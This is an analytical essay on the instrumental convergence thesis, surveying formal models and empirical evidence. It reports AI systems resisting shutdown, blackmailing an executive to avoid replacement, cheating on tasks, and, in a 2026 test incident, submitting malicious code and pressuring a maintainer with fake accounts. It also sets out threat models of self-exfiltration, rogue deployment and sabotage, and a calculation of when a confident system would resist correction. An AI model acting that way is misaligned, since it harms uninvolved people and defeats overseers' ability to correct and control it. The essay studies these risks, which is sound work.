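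The calculation is different for a resolute Sia, but the result is the same. It has ten plans, one for each prize, and nine of them begin with waiting. Neither calculation contradicts Proposition 3. Sia prefers the first prize to the fifth half the time, as with any other pair, but it will use its own desires to decide when to stop waiting, so waiting is not a gamble with fixed odds.

Gallow concludes from this that, other things being equal, Sia is biased towards choices that allow more choices later. Other things may not be equal, since more options take longer to consider, and an agent with more options than its neighbours may provoke resentment and competition.

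Sia also tends to preserve its desires, because keeping them lets it choose the best of several options, while changing them can commit it to one. Suppose Sia will choose between prizes *a* and *b*, but can first change its desires to ones that would make it choose *a*. If it cares only about which prize it gets, it strictly prefers to keep its desires when it likes *b* better, which is half the time, and is indifferent otherwise. If it settles ties with a coin toss, it keeps its desires 75% of the time.

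In the grand-world version, Sia may also care whether its desires change. It then compares the world in which it changes them and gets *a* with the better of the two worlds in which it keeps them. Gallow shows that it keeps them more than half the time. If the three values are independent draws from the same distribution, it keeps them two-thirds of the time. With ten prizes instead of two, it would keep them ten times in eleven, because keeping them would let it pick from ten worlds.

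Pursuing a goal sometimes conflicts with preserving it. If Sia wants only to press the left-hand of two buttons as often as possible, but pressing either button makes it want to press only the other, then it can preserve its goal only by never pressing the button it wants to press. Gallow claims only that desire preservation is more likely than desire change in a great many decisions. Sia also judges the whole future by its present desires, so his result does not apply to the agents in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that abandon a goal and no longer count failing at it as a loss.

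### Why having more choices is not the same as staying alive

A bias towards later choices need not be a bias towards survival, even though a dead agent has no choices. Gallow's counterexample is a game of Russian roulette. Sia can take a safe option, which keeps it alive and ends the game, or play a round with a one in six chance of dying. If it survives the round, it faces the same choice again.

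Suppose the game lasts at most ten rounds. A resolute Sia has 11 plans, from playing no rounds to playing all ten, and ten of them include playing the first round. If Sia is equally likely to choose each plan, as Gallow supposes, it plays the first round 91% of the time, and its overall chance of dying is about 53%. By Proposition 4, plans that stop early are somewhat more likely to be chosen than the others, because they leave less to chance. Gallow expects a sophisticated Sia to take the safe option more often than a resolute one, but still to favour playing.

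The example works because the safe option keeps Sia alive but leaves it nothing further to decide. If the safe option opened up 100 plans for an ordinary future, and all 110 plans were equally likely, Sia would take it 91% of the time. In the model, Sia therefore has no reason to value survival by itself, but it can have a strong reason to value the options that survival usually brings. Bostrom's case for self-preservation needs only the second reason, as long as the safe option leaves Sia further choices. Gallow accepts that whether Sia protects its life depends on the details of its situation.

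### Does the model leave out what makes resources useful?

Jeremy Gillen, in the discussion collected in *All of J. Dmitri Gallow's Comments + Replies*, objects to how the paper interprets Proposition 3. He compares a plan that makes a million small changes to the world with one that first improves technology and then uses it to make 999,999 more changes. Random desires favour each plan half the time. But almost all the best plans could still begin by improving technology, which is what the instrumental convergence thesis is about.

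Gillen is right about this, as the ten prizes show. Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two prizes, yet it waits 90% of the time. Gallow replied to another commenter that Sia's desires are as likely to favour any given plan without self-preservation as any given plan with it. The same point weakens that reply, because we can't infer from comparing pairs of plans what share of the best plans include self-preservation.

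Gallow's bias towards later choices partly answers Gillen, because it reflects how many plans begin with a given act. However, it largely doesn't reflect what those plans can achieve, because of the condition that the values of different worlds are independent. In a grand world, "a cure found with extra computers" and "a cure found without them" are different worlds, and if we learn that Sia treasures one, we can't infer anything about its attitude to the other. By contrast, an agent whose goal is to cure cancer values cures however they come about.

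Suppose there are ten worlds with a cure and ten without. If the values of these worlds are independent draws from the same distribution, the chance that all ten cure worlds rank above all ten others is 1 in 184,756. The cancer system's desires are in the space of possible desires, but a random draw will almost never produce them. The same is true of the pi system and the paperclip system, so this way of sampling nearly excludes the agents that Bostrom uses to explain his thesis.

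We can see how much difference this makes by comparing the computers in the example of Tarsney's framework with a panel of three buttons. The computers let an agent raise the probability of whichever of three outcomes it likes best from one-third to 60%. If the agent takes the panel, it must press one of the buttons, but none of them changes the odds. The table shows how often a random agent would take each option rather than nothing. The last column assumes that values follow the same normal distribution and that each later choice leads to its own set of worlds.

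| Option | Only the outcome matters | Every world's value is independent |
|---|---|---|
| Computers | 100% | 77% |
| Three useless buttons | 50% (indifferent) | 75% |

When each world's value is independent of the others', the computers are hardly more attractive than the buttons. Almost all of the computers' appeal comes from offering three later choices instead of one, rather than from what those choices do. Assuming independence therefore removes most of the shared structure that makes money, energy or computers useful for many goals.

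This is an objection to independence, not to grand worlds. Gallow is right that we shouldn't assume away an agent's preferences about its own acts. But an agent could care somewhat about its methods and much more about results. If its preferences about methods were weak enough, it would nearly always take the computers.

But dropping independence does not overturn Proposition 3. Suppose Sia values all cures alike, but is as likely to hate them as to love them. It would still be as likely to reject as to choose the data centre that raises the chance of a cure from 60% to 90%. More generally, the proposition holds whenever each possible set of desires is as likely as its mirror image around the average. Most such agents favour a resource only if they can decide later what to use it for, as they can with the computers.

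The mirror-image assumption is open to question. Tarsney also requires a kind of symmetry, but his concerns swapping values between outcomes, and it allows for agents that care about one outcome and are indifferent to the rest. If such an agent must choose between a guaranteed cure and an even chance of the digits or the paperclips, the probability that it takes the gamble is two-thirds, because it is equally likely to care about any of the three outcomes and the gamble includes two of them. Gallow's second condition excludes a population of such agents, because they would find more outcomes worthless than valuable.

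Gallow told his critics that he had tried to be charitable to the thesis by choosing the most natural distribution he could think of, and he invited them to suggest a better one. That is reasonable, because anyone who says that Sia will "probably" seek resources is relying on some distribution. But the orthogonality thesis, which he was trying to respect, is only the claim that almost any goal is possible. Not knowing what Sia wants is different from believing that its desires have no pattern. Tarsney avoids assuming independence for this kind of reason.

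### "Grains of truth", but "mostly false"

Gallow calls the thesis "mostly false" but concludes that it contains "some grains of truth", namely the biases towards leaving less to chance, having more choices later and keeping one's desires. Only the last of these is on Bostrom's list.

He also doubts that the three biases add up to a danger to humanity. A world without people might be more predictable, but a plan to get rid of them would depend on how they responded, which is hard to predict. Other agents also tend to force decisions on Sia, so a future without them might offer it fewer choices. The bias towards keeping its desires might lead Sia to resist being shut down and altered, but people could help Sia satisfy those desires as well as threaten them. He thinks we would learn more from empirical work on what future AI systems will want, if they want anything.

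Gallow's verdict of "mostly false" goes further than his results. The reason he gives is that, for most items on the list, there are some decisions in which random desires make Sia no more likely to pursue the item than not. Bostrom claims convergence in a wide range of situations and can accept that it fails in others. To refute him, Gallow would have to show that the failures are typical, but he assigns no probabilities to the decisions Sia might face because he knows of no natural way to do so. Tarsney describes the paper more cautiously, as finding a lack of support for convergent power-seeking without offering a comprehensive argument against it.

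## What can be predicted about an agent whose goals are unknown?

Gallow and Tarsney disagree about how much of the thesis is true, but both treat it as a way to predict the behaviour of an agent whose goals are unknown. Bostrom introduced it for the same purpose. He describes three ways to predict what a superintelligent system will do, and convergence is the one to use when the other two can't be used.

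### Bostrom's three routes

The other two grounds for prediction are competent design and inheritance from a copied human brain. If we know who will build a system and what they will want, we can use design to make predictions before the system exists. Bostrom is warier of inheritance, because copying the brain or enhancing it later could easily corrupt the original person's motives.

An observer who can infer an agent's final goal from its design or inheritance can then work out the means to that goal. Convergence lets the observer predict some of the means without knowing the goal, but not the particular actions the agent will take to pursue them. This limits what people can do with a correct prediction. Operators who rightly expect the cancer system to seek more computing power might guard the second data centre, while the system instead persuades a university to lend it machines.

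Today's AI systems do not fit neatly into any of these routes. Developers choose what a language model learns from and what it is rewarded for, but they do not specify its goals. The model is not a copy of a human brain, but it learns from human writing, and if Amodei is right that it picks up humanlike motivations there, that is a loose kind of inheritance. We therefore know something about its goals, though much less than we would if a competent designer had specified them or the model were a faithful copy of a brain.

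### Sorting strategies into classes

Arbital introduces convergence with a story about explorers who find a huge structure of metal pipes and superconducting cables on a distant planet. They can't tell what it is for, but they can infer that somebody built it for a purpose, because a great many purposes require moving energy efficiently. LessWrong now hosts the Arbital text.

To turn this into a method of prediction, we divide all the strategies open to an agent into a class *X* and everything outside it. For each possible goal *k*, with utility function *U*ₖ, we ask which policy is best:

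πₖ = the policy with the highest expected value of *U*ₖ

A class of policies is convergent if it contains the best policy for most goals that have a short description. Arbital's example has four superintelligent systems. One makes paperclips, another diamonds, a third keeps a button pressed as long as possible, and the last fills galaxies with happy people. Their best policies would differ in most details, but all four would presumably belong to the class "transport matter and energy efficiently".

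The restriction to short descriptions helps explain why this method supports convergence more than Gallow's does. Suppose there are 2,000 possible worlds, and a utility function gives each a score of 0 or 1. There are 2^2000 such functions but fewer than 2^1001 programs of up to 1,000 bits, the longest that Arbital's test allows, so the test excludes nearly all the functions. Those that remain have some pattern, such as a score of 1 for every world with a cancer cure. Gallow's independent draws almost never produce a function like that. Goals that people put into words can reasonably be expected to have short descriptions, but this is less clear for goals that a neural network acquires through training.

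A prediction is safer when it covers a broader class of actions. Arbital acknowledges that nobody knows whether superconductors are the best way to transport energy, so predicting that an agent will use superconducting cables is much riskier than predicting that it will transport energy efficiently. The safest prediction comes from imagining the world as a complicated game in which the agent first chooses between gathering more resources later and never gathering any more. According to Arbital, we can be confident that a capable player would choose the former. That seems right, but partly because the alternative is so extreme. The prediction also covers everything from renting a server for an afternoon to dismantling the Earth.

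Arbital gets a more informative prediction by setting a lower bound on the agent's results. Suppose a superintelligent paperclip maximiser, initially unopposed, could make 10^55 paperclips by spreading as far as possible and using all the matter it can reach. We can't predict what it would actually do, but we should expect it to make at least that many. Anyone who thinks it would instead obey property law and trade with people would have to show how that could yield more. The argument depends on the initial lack of opposition and on the system caring only about the number of paperclips.

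Convergence also limits what observers can infer about an agent's goals from its actions. The explorers learn that the structure has builders but very little about what the builders wanted. If nearly every purpose requires cables, finding them barely changes the odds of one purpose over another. Similarly, if nearly every goal would lead an AI system to acquire computers, we learn little about its goal from seeing it do so.

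### Why no ranking by power always works

Tarsney proves that no single measure of power ranks every possible situation in a way that lets us predict that an agent with unknown goals will move up the ranking (Proposition 5). Such a measure would be more convenient than Arbital's method, which requires a judgement about each class of strategies.

Suppose again that exactly one of three things will happen: a cancer cure, a record calculation of pi or a warehouse full of paperclips. The agent must choose between two kinds of influence. With a veto, it can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other two equally likely. With a boost, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/5, leaving the other two with 1/5 each.

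| How the agent values the three outcomes | Expected utility with the veto | Expected utility with the boost | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 (two outcomes satisfy it) | 1 | 4/5 | Veto |
| 1, 1/2, 0 | 3/4 | 7/10 | Veto |
| 1, 0, 0 (only one outcome satisfies it) | 1/2 | 3/5 | Boost |

An agent satisfied by two of the three outcomes mainly wants to avoid the third, and the veto lets it rule that outcome out. An agent satisfied by only one outcome gains more from making that outcome more likely. Tarsney calls these agents "easy to please" and "hard to please".

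His conditions on a random agent do not determine which type to expect, because they can all hold in a population where almost every agent is easy to please and also in one where almost every agent is hard to please. Nearly all agents in the first population would take the veto, while nearly all in the second would take the boost. A complete ranking has to place the veto above the boost, below it or level with it. Each of these predictions is false for at least one of the populations, since even a tie implies that agents choose the two equally often.

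One seemingly promising measure of power that Tarsney considers does not always predict which option most agents would choose. It takes the highest probability that the agent could give to each set of outcomes and averages these probabilities. Three outcomes form eight sets, including the empty set and the set of all three. The average is about 0.69 for the veto and 0.65 for the boost, so the veto confers more power by this measure. But in a population of hard-to-please agents, nearly everyone would take the boost.

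We could predict the choice again if we made a definite assumption about the agent's goals. An agent does better with the veto whenever it values the middle outcome at more than a third of the way from the worst to the best. If the three utilities are independent and every value is equally likely, the middle one is equally likely to fall anywhere between the other two, so two-thirds of random agents take the veto. But that assumption, like any other, is hard to justify for the agents we want to predict. Tarsney concludes that a notion of power that doesn't account for how agents get their goals will fail either to rank some situations or to predict what agents choose.

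### When near-absolute power is within reach

The two types of agent mostly agree if one option is good enough. Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power can always get the outcome it values most, so no expected-utility maximiser could do better in any other position.

A third option in the example could be absolute power, which is worth 1 to every agent in the table. The hard-to-please agent would otherwise get 3/5 from the boost, so it would accept up to a 40% risk of its worst outcome to obtain absolute power. The agent in the middle row would accept up to a 25% risk. The easy-to-please agent would accept no risk, because the veto already guarantees it an outcome it values at 1.

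No real agent could be certain of bringing about the outcome it chose, but Tarsney points out that small changes in what an agent can do have only a small effect on how attractive its position is. Suppose the third option lets the agent give any one outcome a probability of 95%, with the remaining 5% split evenly between the other two. If utilities are independent and every value is equally likely, about 95% of random agents would choose this option over both the veto and the boost. The exceptions are agents that like two outcomes almost equally and so prefer to rule out the third. They fall under Tarsney's qualification about agents that already have very good prospects or would have to sacrifice too much.

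The qualification applies in many more cases in a world of many comparable powers. Tarsney observes that even the most powerful people today cannot hope for anything like absolute power, and that pursuing power is usually risky and rules out some attractive alternatives, such as a quiet private life. If a failed attempt at the 95% option leads to the agent's worst outcome, the hard-to-please agent should try only if its chance of success is above about 63%, and the agent in the middle row only if its chance is above about 78%. Against capable rivals, the chance might be far lower. Both agents would then do better to choose between positions like the veto and the boost, and we can't predict which they would choose without knowing more about their goals.

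A forecast based on convergence also requires a forecast about the world in which the agent will act. It is most informative about the case Bostrom had in mind, a superintelligence without serious rivals, and less informative about systems that work under supervision alongside many others. That makes it hard to test, because nobody can observe how AI systems behave when near-absolute power is within their reach.

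### Evidence about the goals of trained systems

Developers know a good deal about a system they have trained, so they are not as ignorant as Tarsney's model assumes. Thorstad argues that predictions about such a system need assumptions about its architecture, capacity to learn and training environment. Krakovna and Kramar take just a first step in this direction by counting only the goals compatible with training.

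*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an online essay, starts from the training process. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever in a system led to rewarded behaviour. We can therefore ask, for any motivation, whether a system that had it would act in ways that caused training to strengthen that motivation and developers to deploy the system. The essay describes three kinds of motivation that do well by this standard. Fitness-seekers want reward, or something closely tied to being selected. Schemers want something that being selected would help them get later, such as many paperclips in the distant future. The third kind is a patchwork of narrower motivations that together earn high reward.

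In this model, the convergence thesis applies only to schemers. They could have almost any long-term goal, but the essay holds that we can "somewhat reliably" predict that they will seek long-term power, because it is useful for almost all such goals. The other two kinds need separate predictions. A fitness-seeker may keep following whatever incentives it meets after deployment, and a patchwork's behavior depends on its parts.

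Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose an observer thinks a system has a 10% chance of being a schemer, a 20% chance of being a fitness-seeker and a 70% chance of being a patchwork, and that these would seek long-term power with probabilities of 90%, 20% and 5%:

probability of seeking long-term power = 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.165

An observer who knew only that the system had some long-term goal would have said 90%. Most of the difference comes from how likely the system is to be a schemer, which the convergence thesis does not address. The essay gives considerations on both sides. There are far more possible long-term goals than ways of seeking fitness, which favours schemers, although this is another counting argument. But training may favour a system that wants reward directly, because it does not need to reason about how reward serves some distant goal.

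Good behaviour in training reveals little about an agent's goals, partly because of instrumental convergence. A schemer has an instrumental reason to do what earns reward, so it may behave exactly like a fitness-seeker. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up essay, stresses that very similar behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment. It adds that the model leaves out how an AI's motivations might change when the AI reflects on them.

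Developers can look for situations in which different motivations would lead to different behaviour. In what the original essay calls an honest test, they credibly offer a system high reward for harmful behaviour. A system that wants only reward should accept, even if it knows that the developers will then try to train the tendency out of it. A system that wants influence after deployment should decline, to avoid revealing its aim. But declining would not prove that a system was scheming, since a well-behaved system would decline too.

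Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that the misalignment people observe is still somewhat incoherent but increasingly resembles fitness-seeking, which the paper considers safer in many ways than classic scheming. If that continues, assuming an unknown long-term goal would be a poor way to predict what many AI systems will do, though fitness-seekers could still be dangerous. According to *The Veto Variable*, it is an open empirical question whether the most advanced trained systems represent being switched off as undesirable.

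### How threat models use the thesis

Laboratories and evaluators now publish threat models, which describe how AI systems could cause serious harm and assess how likely that is. These documents combine convergent reasoning with evidence about particular systems. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), on Claude Opus 4, examines possible pathways to catastrophe. For each, it states how much reassurance comes from the model's limited capabilities, evidence about its goals and values, the company's ability to detect and respond to dangerous behaviour, and factors specific to that pathway.

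Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists eight pathways by which a model could sabotage an organisation that relies on it. Several resemble the convergent subgoals. A model might copy itself out of the company's control and operate on its own, which would help it survive, or run unnoticed on the company's computers, which would also give it resources. It might poison the training data of later models, perhaps to pass on its own goals. Someone who knew Bostrom's list of subgoals could have anticipated much of this without knowing anything about Claude.

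Anthropic relied on evidence about Claude Opus 4.6's goals when it judged the risk of sabotage from the model to be "very low but not negligible". It cited experience with earlier models, the incentives in training and the results of an alignment assessment, which looks for signs of dangerous goals. It could not have used any of this evidence if it had treated the model's goals as unknown.

Convergence still weakens the evidence from the alignment assessment, because a model with dangerous goals would have a reason to pass it. Anthropic therefore also has to argue that the model could not have undermined the assessment. Part of its case is that Claude Opus 4.6 is not reliable enough at complex tasks and can do only a limited amount of reasoning that observers cannot read. That part will weaken as models improve. Anthropic evaluated a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, for power-seeking,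 which is a way to test the thesis's prediction.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), such agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without people's knowledge. *Landmark new METR report*, from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, traces the motive to training that rewards agents for solving problems by any means, or for convincing people that they have solved them. METR found that agents routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks.

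This is still an argument from ends to means, because extra computing power could help an agent with many of the problems it might face. But it starts from the knowledge that training has made the agent try very hard to complete its tasks, so it doesn't depend on assuming that the agent's goals were drawn at random from all possible goals. It also suggests a remedy that the general thesis does not, which is to change what training rewards.

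A list of convergent subgoals can also miss dangerous behaviour. On Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues recall 2025 experiments in which models from several companies would blackmail a user in simulated scenarios to avoid being shut down. We would expect something like this from Omohundro's argument about the chess robot. In 2026, they added four simulated case studies, in which models covertly changed code, helped users commit fraud, mislabelled transcripts to influence later outcomes and coached whistleblowers. Some of these acts might serve a hidden goal, but helping a user commit fraud is not on any of the published lists. Anthropic's threat model allows for such cases because it includes models that pursue dangerous goals only occasionally and models that make mistakes when the stakes are high.

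## Would an AI with harmless or human-approved goals pursue the same subgoals?

Most of the goals in the standard examples are harmless, like calculating digits of pi or fetching coffee, and some are widely wanted, like curing cancer. The danger comes from the means, so approving of an AI system's goal doesn't settle whether its subgoals are dangerous. That depends on whether the system's goals also cover the things its means would damage. A harmless goal may leave people out, and a good goal may cover only part of what people want. But a system might also have goals that include people's welfare and their authority to decide.

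### Coffee, cancer and human welfare

Russell's coffee robot and Bostrom's pi system both have reasons to avoid being switched off. Neither goal concerns people, so harm to people doesn't count for or against anything these systems do. The robot isn't trying to knock anyone over, but if knocking someone over saves time, its goal gives it no reason to go around them. The two goals are equally harmless, so if the robot is less dangerous, that is mainly because its goal is much smaller.

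Russell also gives an example of a good goal that covers too little, which Thorstad quotes from the 2019 book *Human Compatible*. People ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer, ideally as quickly as possible, because someone dies of it every 3.5 seconds. The system reads all the biomedical literature within hours. Within weeks, it has given everyone several kinds of tumour, because testing its compounds on every person is the fastest way to find a cure. For a system with this goal, asking for consent or being switched off would only delay the cure.

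*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* includes a milder test case, in which an AI system is helping to organise a climate conference. The system's primary goal is to have the greatest possible positive impact on climate action. It learns that influential sceptics plan to attend and might disrupt the event. Keeping them out on a pretext might well serve the goal as written, though it might appal the organisers.

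Suppose instead that the cancer system counts every death, whatever the cause. One cancer death every 3.5 seconds is about 9 million a year, so a cure that arrived five years early would save about 45 million lives. If the system gave tumours to 8 billion people, the trial would kill more people than it saved if more than about 0.6% of them died. The system still has the same reason to seek a fast cure, but it now has a much stronger reason not to get one this way.

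A system that only counted deaths could still accept some plans of this kind. Cancer kills about 24,700 people a day at Russell's rate, so a secret trial that killed 10,000 people and brought the cure forward by one day would save more lives than it took. Most people would still forbid it, because those 10,000 never agreed to take part. A system that shared this judgement would have to have goals that account for consent and for who is entitled to make such decisions, as well as for how many people live.

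Even an AI with harmless or human-approved goals has some reason to survive and acquire resources, though other reasons can outweigh it. A system that does good would do less of it if it were switched off, and could do more with more computers. Human welfare is also an open-ended goal, since there is always another disease to treat, so a benevolent system might have as much use for resources as a paperclip maximiser. Goal Realization, the claim about what would be useful, therefore applies to good goals about as well as to bad ones. Goal Pursuit is less secure for good goals, because the harm of taking resources from people and the lack of permission both count against taking them.

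Thorstad doubts that a capable system would interpret an instruction as narrowly as the system in Russell's story does. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he describes as far from the best, what it would do as a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible. Its answer listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research, its reply rejected the idea and gave its aim as saving lives without causing unnecessary harm. This is good evidence that the model could identify what people would want, but weaker evidence of what a model would do halfway through a long task, when it is close to the goal and nobody is asking about ethics.

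### A well-meaning system that people want to correct

Bostrom's argument for goal preservation applies to good goals too, so even a system that cares about people has a reason to resist changes it thinks would make it worse.

Imagine a system that distributes medicines among hospitals. Its operators want to change how it weighs one patient's interests against another's. If its present values are right, the change will do harm, which we can put at 100 units of welfare. If they are wrong, the change will prevent a loss of 1,000 units. Let *p* be the system's confidence that its values are right:

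expected gain from resisting = *p* × 100 − (1 − *p*) × 1,000 = 1,100*p* − 1,000

Resisting serves the system's own goals better than not resisting if *p* is above about 91%. At 99% confidence, the expected gain from resisting is 89 units. A system that didn't care about people would not have this reason to resist, though it might have others.

But the request for correction is itself evidence that the system's values are faulty. Suppose operators ask for a correction in 90% of cases where a system's values are faulty and in 5% of cases where they are fine. A system that was 99% confident in its values should then lower its confidence to about 85%, which is below the threshold, so it should accept the correction. A system that was 99.9% confident should lower its confidence only to about 98%, and it would still expect to gain about 80 units by resisting.

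A modest system that respects its operators' judgement will therefore often accept correction for the sake of the people it serves. This doesn't help much with the kind of system that operators most need to correct, which is one that has faulty values and is very sure of them.

Developers could make the system value its operators' authority for its own sake. If resisting a legitimate correction counted as a loss of 200 units, the system would accept correction in all of these cases. But if every other stake were ten times as large, the very confident system would expect to gain about 800 units by resisting, and the 200-unit loss would no longer be enough to stop it. Alternatively, the system could accept any legitimate correction without weighing the good that resisting might do. It would then sometimes accept a mistaken correction. With the original stakes and 99.9% initial confidence, accepting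 loses about 80 units on average by the system's own estimate, but it allows operators to correct a system that is confident and wrong. The system might still have a reason to influence whether the operators try to correct it at all, for instance by reporting its results selectively, unless its respect for their authority extends to that.

### Do subgoals come with limits of their own?

According to a more hopeful argument, instrumental goals contain limits that final goals lack. If a laboratory system's only final goal is to analyse one blood sample, it has no reason to keep the equipment working afterwards. If the analysis is a means to treating patients, ruining the equipment would spoil the next analysis, so the system has a reason to leave everything in working order. Since it can't know exactly what the next patient will need, it also has a reason to avoid using up anything that might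 be useful later.

Suppose that several systems work for the same hospital and share the goal of treating its patients. They all need machines, chemicals and staff time, which is a small case of convergence, but none of them has a reason to hoard. Each serves the shared goal better by keeping these resources available to the others, putting equipment and supplies where the others expect to find them, and making its own plans easy to follow. The list of convergent subgoals then becomes a list of things to avoid disrupting. A system that avoided disrupting them anywhere in the world would stay out of the way of most people's goals without having to know what those goals were.

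The argument shows that a system need not seize as much as possible of whatever is useful for many goals. But the limits protect only the rest of the system's own plan. They give the hospital's systems no reason to spare a rival hospital's equipment, and Russell's cancer system could give people tumours without disrupting any other part of its plan, unless it needed healthy people later. The limits would cover everybody only if the system treated everybody's projects as it treats parts of its own plan, and treating them that way is already a large part of having good goals.

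A bolder version of the proposal would build a system with only instrumental goals and no final ones. If each goal in a finite set is a means to another goal in the set, the chain of reasons must be circular, and it is unclear what would give the system a reason to do one thing rather than another. People's projects also compete, and a rule against getting in anyone's way doesn't determine whom the system should favour when two groups need the same data centre. Nobody has yet specified such a system mathematically or shown how to train one.

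### Harmless goals in a simulated company

Researchers have tested whether existing AI systems use harmful means for harmless goals. In June 2025, Anthropic reported on tests of 16 models from developers including Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic itself. The models worked inside simulated companies and had goals such as serving American interests. Fortune (2025) reported that the models normally refused harmful requests but sometimes resorted to blackmail or corporate espionage when they could not meet their goals any other way. In the best-known scenario, the model could blackmail an executive who was about to replace it. According to VentureBeat, leading models blackmailed the executive in 65% to 96% of runs when they faced both a goal conflict and the threat of replacement.

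*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that models often disobeyed direct commands not to cause harm, and that they blackmailed more often when their written reasoning treated the scenario as real.

These results support a limited form of Goal Pursuit, in which a system with an acceptable goal harms someone to protect that goal or to stay in operation. They don't show how often this would happen in ordinary use, because Anthropic designed the scenarios to leave the models few other options. If such a situation arose once in 100,000 deployments, a 96% rate would mean about one case per 100,000 deployments.

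Role-play is another plausible explanation. A scenario that gives a model a threat to its existence and a compromising secret resembles the opening of a thriller, and a model that has learned from fiction may continue the story. The higher rate in runs that the models treated as real is evidence against this explanation. It isn't decisive, because a model playing a character would also write as if the events were real.

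*Narration-of-Thought* (2026) later repeated two of the scenarios, including the one about corporate espionage, with four models, but found no harmful action in 48 runs. That rules out rates close to those found in 2025 for these models as a group, although a true rate of 5% would still produce 48 harmless runs about 9% of the time. The paper suggests that the scenarios had been public so long that every developer's training now leads models to refuse them. If so, the models may have learned not to blackmail in stories of this type without becoming any less willing to use harmful means elsewhere.

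### Do models weigh the harm against the goal?

A blackmail rate doesn't show whether the model weighed its goal against the harm. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, looked for such weighing in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an older open-weight model. They wrote lists of goals and harms, then asked the model which goal in a pair would be worse to lose and which harm in a pair was more severe. Its answers gave each goal an importance score and each harm a severity score. The researchers then paired goals with harms and asked the model whether it would do the harm to save the goal or refuse and lose the goal.

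The two scores explained over half of the variation in choices that Jaipersaud and Creager had held back from fitting their model. The relationship was roughly additive:

leaning towards harm ≈ constant + *b* × (importance of the goal) − *c* × (severity of the harm)

The leaning is the difference between the model's scores for the two possible answers, and *b* and *c* are positive numbers. Harm to people therefore affected the leaning and could outweigh the goal, as it should in a system that cares about people. But the more important the goal, the more the model leaned towards causing harm. The goals from the well-known safety tests were only moderately important to it. These results suggest that a noble goal, such as preventing many deaths, could make a system more willing to use harmful means than a trivial one would.

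Jaipersaud and Creager also split the rate of harmful action into two parts: the share of runs in which the model decided, by either doing the harm or refusing and giving up the goal, and the share of those decisions that were harmful. A harmful-action rate of 10% could mean that a model always decided and chose harm in 10% of runs, or that it decided in 20% of runs and chose harm in half of them. In their simulated office, where the model had to use tools over several steps, low rates came mostly from runs in which it made neither choice. These include any runs in which the model referred the matter to someone else or found a safe alternative, so we can't tell from a low rate how the model would choose if it had to.

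The model's behaviour also depended on how the scenario was presented. It was more likely to refuse when the setting was fictional, more likely to cause harm when it replied with an action rather than in words, and less likely to act harmfully when it had to discover the conflict for itself. A rate measured in one scenario is therefore a poor estimate of how a model weighs goals against harms. These findings come from one model, and newer ones may behave differently.

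### Resisting shutdown

Palisade, a research group, tested whether models would allow themselves to be shut down. According to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), models from several developers resisted at quite different rates, and xAI's Grok 4 resisted most. The paper attributes the resistance to training choices rather than to the nature of language models. This fits better with Omohundro's claim about tendencies that designers can counteract than with a claim that nearly all capable systems will resist.

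*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an objection from Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda that the models may have had conflicting instructions. A model told both to finish a task and to allow a shutdown may put the task first. This objection is serious if the experiment is meant to show that a model defies its users, because the model may have misunderstood what they wanted. It matters less for the coffee example, in which the robot also disables its off switch only to complete its task. Thorstad holds that substantially more empirical evidence is needed to show that advanced AI will be catastrophically difficult to shut down.

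### The 2026 incident at the UK AI Security Institute

A test that went wrong provided more direct evidence. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that internet access was on, the usual cyber safeguards were off, and the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

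The assigned goal was harmless and human-approved. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined why the model went so far beyond that goal in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. They took the model's summary of its work just before the attack, added statements that the maintainer was a real and uninvolved person, and had the model continue in a simulator without internet access. With about four such statements, Mythos 5 would usually say, if asked, that the attack was out of scope and would harm someone. Yet it continued the attack in every run, even with 16 statements. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in only three of 25 runs.

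An explicit prohibition therefore had far more effect than information about harm. This matters for systems meant to care about both welfare and authority. In this setting, Mythos 5 behaved much more like a system that usually obeys orders than like one that avoids hurting people because doing so is wrong.

Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they answered that attacking would harm a real person. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between answers and actions was clear in just three models. Still, the result weakens Thorstad's argument from GPT-4o's sensible answers, since a model can give the right answer about an action and take it anyway.

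The researchers also tested eight models in 100 new simulated scenarios. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main explanation in its reasoning when it did not.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not proceeding |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
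| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

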